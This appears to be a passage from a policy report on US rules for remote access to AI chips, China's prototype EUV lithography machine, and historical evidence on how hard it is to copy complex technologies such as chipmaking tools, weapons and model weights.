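*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) converts the threshold to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Under the assumptions in the copies table, 750 chips could run about 600 copies in the low case and 73,000 in the high case. That many chips is too few to train a leading model but plenty for a hacking unit to run a stolen one.

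The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that are linked and share their work. This suits training, where the chips have to exchange data constantly. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to be connected, so a user could rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres and run as many copies as on 7,000 chips in one place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers access through intermediaries and that suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers. With those checks, data centres would have to detect a single customer renting under ten different names.

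The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the department thought it needed a new law. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures without naming any, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

A state would probably keep stolen weights off foreign servers even without the new rule, so the rule limits a stolen model mainly by sending other work back to China, where it would compete with the model for chips. The amount of work is uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of them, a share chosen only for illustration, that would equal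 between 35 and 69 per cent of the chips inside China at the end of 2025.

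## Copying the machines that make AI chips

A state that can't buy or rent enough AI chips has to make its own, and making the best ones requires a machine that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China. But Chinese engineers built their own prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

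### What the machine does

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. Finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. ASML's newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres.

1. A laser fires at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma gives off EUV light.
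2. Curved mirrors collect the light and guide it through a near-vacuum, because air and glass would absorb it.
3. The light bounces off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip.
4. More mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then turn the printed pattern into part of the circuit.

Finer circuits let a chip do more calculations with the same amount of power. A factory without EUV can still print fairly fine patterns by exposing each layer several times with DUV light. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts the limit of this method at the 7-nanometre generation of chips. (The number is a label and no longer measures any part of the chip.) TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips, reached that generation in 2018 and is now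 at the 2-nanometre generation.

Repeated exposure is also expensive. It slows production and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, as Xataka's *ASML advierte* explains. For example, if a chip had 20 fine layers and each exposure spoiled 1 per cent of the chips, 82 per cent would survive with one exposure per layer, but only 45 per cent with four.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

The Chinese engineers finished the prototype in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor because they could not make it as small as ASML's most advanced machines, which are about the size of a school bus. The prototype generates EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip.

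The builders included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers and scientists from ASML. Reuters' sources thought the copying would have been nearly impossible without them. Some received identity cards with false names and had to use those names even with former colleagues. China's recruitment drive for chip experts offered signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan, or about $420,000. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

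The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. The prototype also reportedly contains export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk. The recordings presumably help the project keep workers' skills after they leave.

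The Chinese team's biggest weakness is its mirrors. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which needs months to make them, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain any as good. Small differences in reflectivity matter because the light bounces off one mirror after another. If each of ten mirrors reflects 70 per cent of the light, just under 3 per cent reaches the wafer. At 65 per cent, only 1.3 per cent does, and the machine prints less than half as fast.

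Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government responded to its questions. In October 2026, however, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the prototype as having produced no chips, and no report of a working chip appears to have followed by the start of December.

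### When would it make chips?

The table combines the dates from Reuters and from Low and colleagues with later estimates from *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools* (Kyriasoglou and Engle) and *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

| Who | Date of estimate | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Reported December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
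| People close to the project | December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm | March 2026 | EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use | By 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial chip production | Late 2030s |
| UBS, a bank | September 2026 | Chinese EUV technology | 2036 or later |
| Frank Rohmund of Zeiss | September 2026 | Chinese EUV machines | About 2041 |
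| Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up | October 2026 | A commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 |

Most of these estimates are compatible because they describe different events. A laboratory could make a few working chips in 2030 and still need most of the decade to equip a profitable factory. The press has sometimes confused making the first working chips with mass production. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, for example, gives 2028 as the target for mass production.

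ASML's history supports the later dates. It had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin commercial production with EUV until 2019. At the same pace, the Shenzhen machine would lead to commercial production in 2043 if it is comparable to ASML's 2001 prototype, or in 2038 if it is as good as the 2006 machines.

China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked and can study finished parts. But it has to develop suppliers, while ASML could hire existing ones. Commercial production in the late 2030s seems a reasonable guess, and a few working chips by about 2030 are plausible.

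Nearly everyone who offers a date has a stake in the answer. Langdao Silex needs investors, and Jo reports that its light source falls far short of what a factory requires. ASML and Zeiss want to reassure theirs. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that China was 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He had given the same range in 2024, so either China has not narrowed the gap since then or the range is too wide to show that it has.

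### From one machine to a factory

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. A factory also needs masks, coatings and cleaning methods that suit the machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that getting all this to work together takes decades of know-how. Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV despite knowing lithography extremely well.

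ASML also had help from its customers. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised €1.38 billion for its research and paid another €3.85 billion for shares, according to Lidovky.cz's *Čína staví vlastní litografy, bez nichž nevznikne žádný čip* (2026). They also gave ASML years of experience from real production lines, which money alone could not buy. The Chinese state can supply the money and guarantee a market, but its chipmakers will still need years to gain that experience.

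China's progress with an older type of machine suggests how slow copying can be. In July 2026, Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun making immersion DUV machines, a technology from around 2005 that uses a layer of water to sharpen the light. James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Low and colleagues do not expect Chinese immersion machines to be used at large scale to make 7-nanometre chips until the mid-2030s.

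ASML is also widening its lead in the number of EUV machines. It delivered 44 in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026, while the Shenzhen team would have only one even if it succeeded now.

### Why copying may have become harder

Weapons makers face many of the same problems. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past 150 years, even for a country with excellent spies.

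Complex machines are harder to copy because more parts can interfere with each other in more ways. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three hundred parts form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 form about 45 billion. The parts in most of those pairs never affect each other, so the comparison overstates the added difficulty, but a copier still has far more to get right.

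Copying a more complex machine also demands more of the copier's own industry. During the First World War, car makers could switch to making aircraft engines. Today a copier needs specialised laboratories, test sites and tools, and people who know how to use them. Soviet spies learned how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Shenzhen team has a similar problem with mirrors.

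Gilli and Gilli's next premise is that much of the important knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. They cite a material that the United States had made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s and later needed again. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million, because few records survived and almost all the experts had left. Better records might have solved part of the problem, which weakens the example.

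Finally, no single person knows enough to build a modern weapon. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector from the F-35 project could therefore supply only a fraction of the knowledge needed to build the aircraft.

Gilli and Gilli conclude from a comparison of two cases that spying no longer lets a rising power catch up quickly. Germany matched HMS *Dreadnought*, the most advanced British battleship of 1906, within three to five years despite having little access to British technology. China had far more access to foreign technology, but after 20 years its stealth fighter was still inferior to the American F-22.

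Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, wrote in The Diplomat (2019) that the argument had enormous implications if it was right. But he objected that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. If so, the Germans may have been quick because *Dreadnought* was easier to copy, not because they lived in a simpler age.

Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that several of *Dreadnought*'s technologies were very new and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. They added that the growth in complexity since 1906 outweighs any difference between types of invention. That is plausible, but two cases can't separate the effect of the period from the effect of the type of invention.

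The debate continued in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*. Michael Horowitz had earlier warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. His warning seems to fit software better than fighter jets.

The EUV prototype supports Gilli and Gilli's premises more than their conclusion. China needed people with tacit knowledge, but it hired a team of them. Unlike a fighter jet, which may lose every battle if it is inferior, a copied chip machine also doesn't have to match the original. An inferior machine mostly makes each chip more expensive, and a government can choose to pay the extra cost.

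### What spies did for the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a state copying a complex weapon with the help of spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union details of its design. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, then followed the American route, according to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research".

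The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Estimates of the time saved vary:

- Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had saved between one and two years, as *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported at the time.
- Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives the same range for Fuchs and another spy, Hall, together.
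- The historian David Holloway is vaguer, at "months or even years", according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).
- The Ukrainian magazine Babel puts the saving at three years or more.

If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, it cut the time from Hiroshima to the first Soviet test by between a fifth and a third. Spies could not supply uranium, which the Soviet Union got from East Germany, Czechoslovakia, and deposits in Central Asia that it used prisoners to mine. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, also credits excellent pre-war physics and a state that could direct all its resources to one project.

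The Soviet Union took about as long to go from one bomb to a few hundred as it had taken to build the first. By common estimates, it had about five weapons in 1950 and 200 in 1955, when the United States had more than 2,000.

The gap between a first success and useful quantities is probably wider for EUV machines than for bombs, because a chip machine has to print accurately day and night for years, while a bomb has to work only once. The Soviet case still shows how much a government will spend on something it considers vital. China could run poor machines at a heavy loss to make chips for its military long before any company would find them worth buying.

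Some of the most useful information was never secret. Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was possible. ASML's sales likewise prove that EUV works, so Chinese engineers know it can be done.

### Protecting the machines

The evidence is strongest for export licences. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and none has been sold there. People familiar with the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. China's most advanced factories still mostly make 7-nanometre chips, eight years after TSMC started making them.

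This is good evidence that the licences delay chip production. It is less clear that they delay copying, because they also give China a reason to copy. Fouquet and Rohmund both say this, though their companies profit from sales to China. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue from machine sales. China began its recruitment drive in 2019, soon after the American pressure started, but Rohmund says Beijing has been working on lithography for decades. Fouquet concedes that even a more motivated China has "a very, very long way to go", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026).

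Engineers trying to copy chipmaking machines can study the older models sold to China. The country imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Fouquet says the machines ASML now supplies to China use a design from 2015, and he would rather keep the country several generations behind than cut it off. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would block more of these sales and limit China's output of 7-nanometre chips, but engineers could still take apart the machines already in China.

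Controls on parts have often failed. Reuters found ASML lithography equipment on a Chinese auction site as recently as October 2025. Controls appear to work much better for Zeiss mirrors, probably because one company makes them and few used ones exist. Governments might therefore gain more by tracking a few irreplaceable parts than by trying to track them all.

ASML could also refuse to service machines or send spare parts. This should gradually reduce what a Chinese factory can produce, since such complicated machines need constant maintenance. There is little public evidence that refusing would delay copying, and it might speed copying up by forcing the factory's engineers to learn how the machine works.

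Remote disabling has a similar limit, because it would make a machine hard for an invader to use but would not stop them from taking it apart. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely switch off its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The method has not been tested in any publicly known case.

Rules for staff have the worst record. ASML shares EUV knowledge with only selected employees and makes everyone sign a confidentiality agreement, but European privacy law limits how closely it can track people who leave. In 2019 ASML won $845 million from a former engineer accused of stealing secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support. The Netherlands is preparing security checks for people who work with sensitive technology. These may stop some people who apply for jobs in order to steal secrets, but they come too late for a retired engineer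 who already has the knowledge and accepts a job in Shenzhen.

### Which parts of AI are like a machine, and which are like a file?

Model weights are the clearest example of a file. Gilli and Gilli's argument barely applies to them because the developer has already made all the parts work together. Leaked hacking tools are similar. The chips that run the weights, and the factories that make those chips, are in the same category as the EUV machine.

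An engineer can write down some of the know-how behind a model, such as a clever training method. Other parts, such as keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months or sensing early that a training run is going wrong, depend much more on experience. An army's ability to use a model, like a chipmaking machine, is hard to reproduce, since nobody can copy the trust and habits that its officers develop in training.

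If a stolen AI model can work out for itself what experienced engineers know, a rival will need fewer of them. In 2019, before language models could do much engineering work, Gilli and Gilli thought AI could assist human intuition in engineering but not replace it. A stolen model should help most with software, where an engineer can test an idea in minutes or hours, and will help less with EUV optics, where testing one idea may mean waiting months for a mirror.
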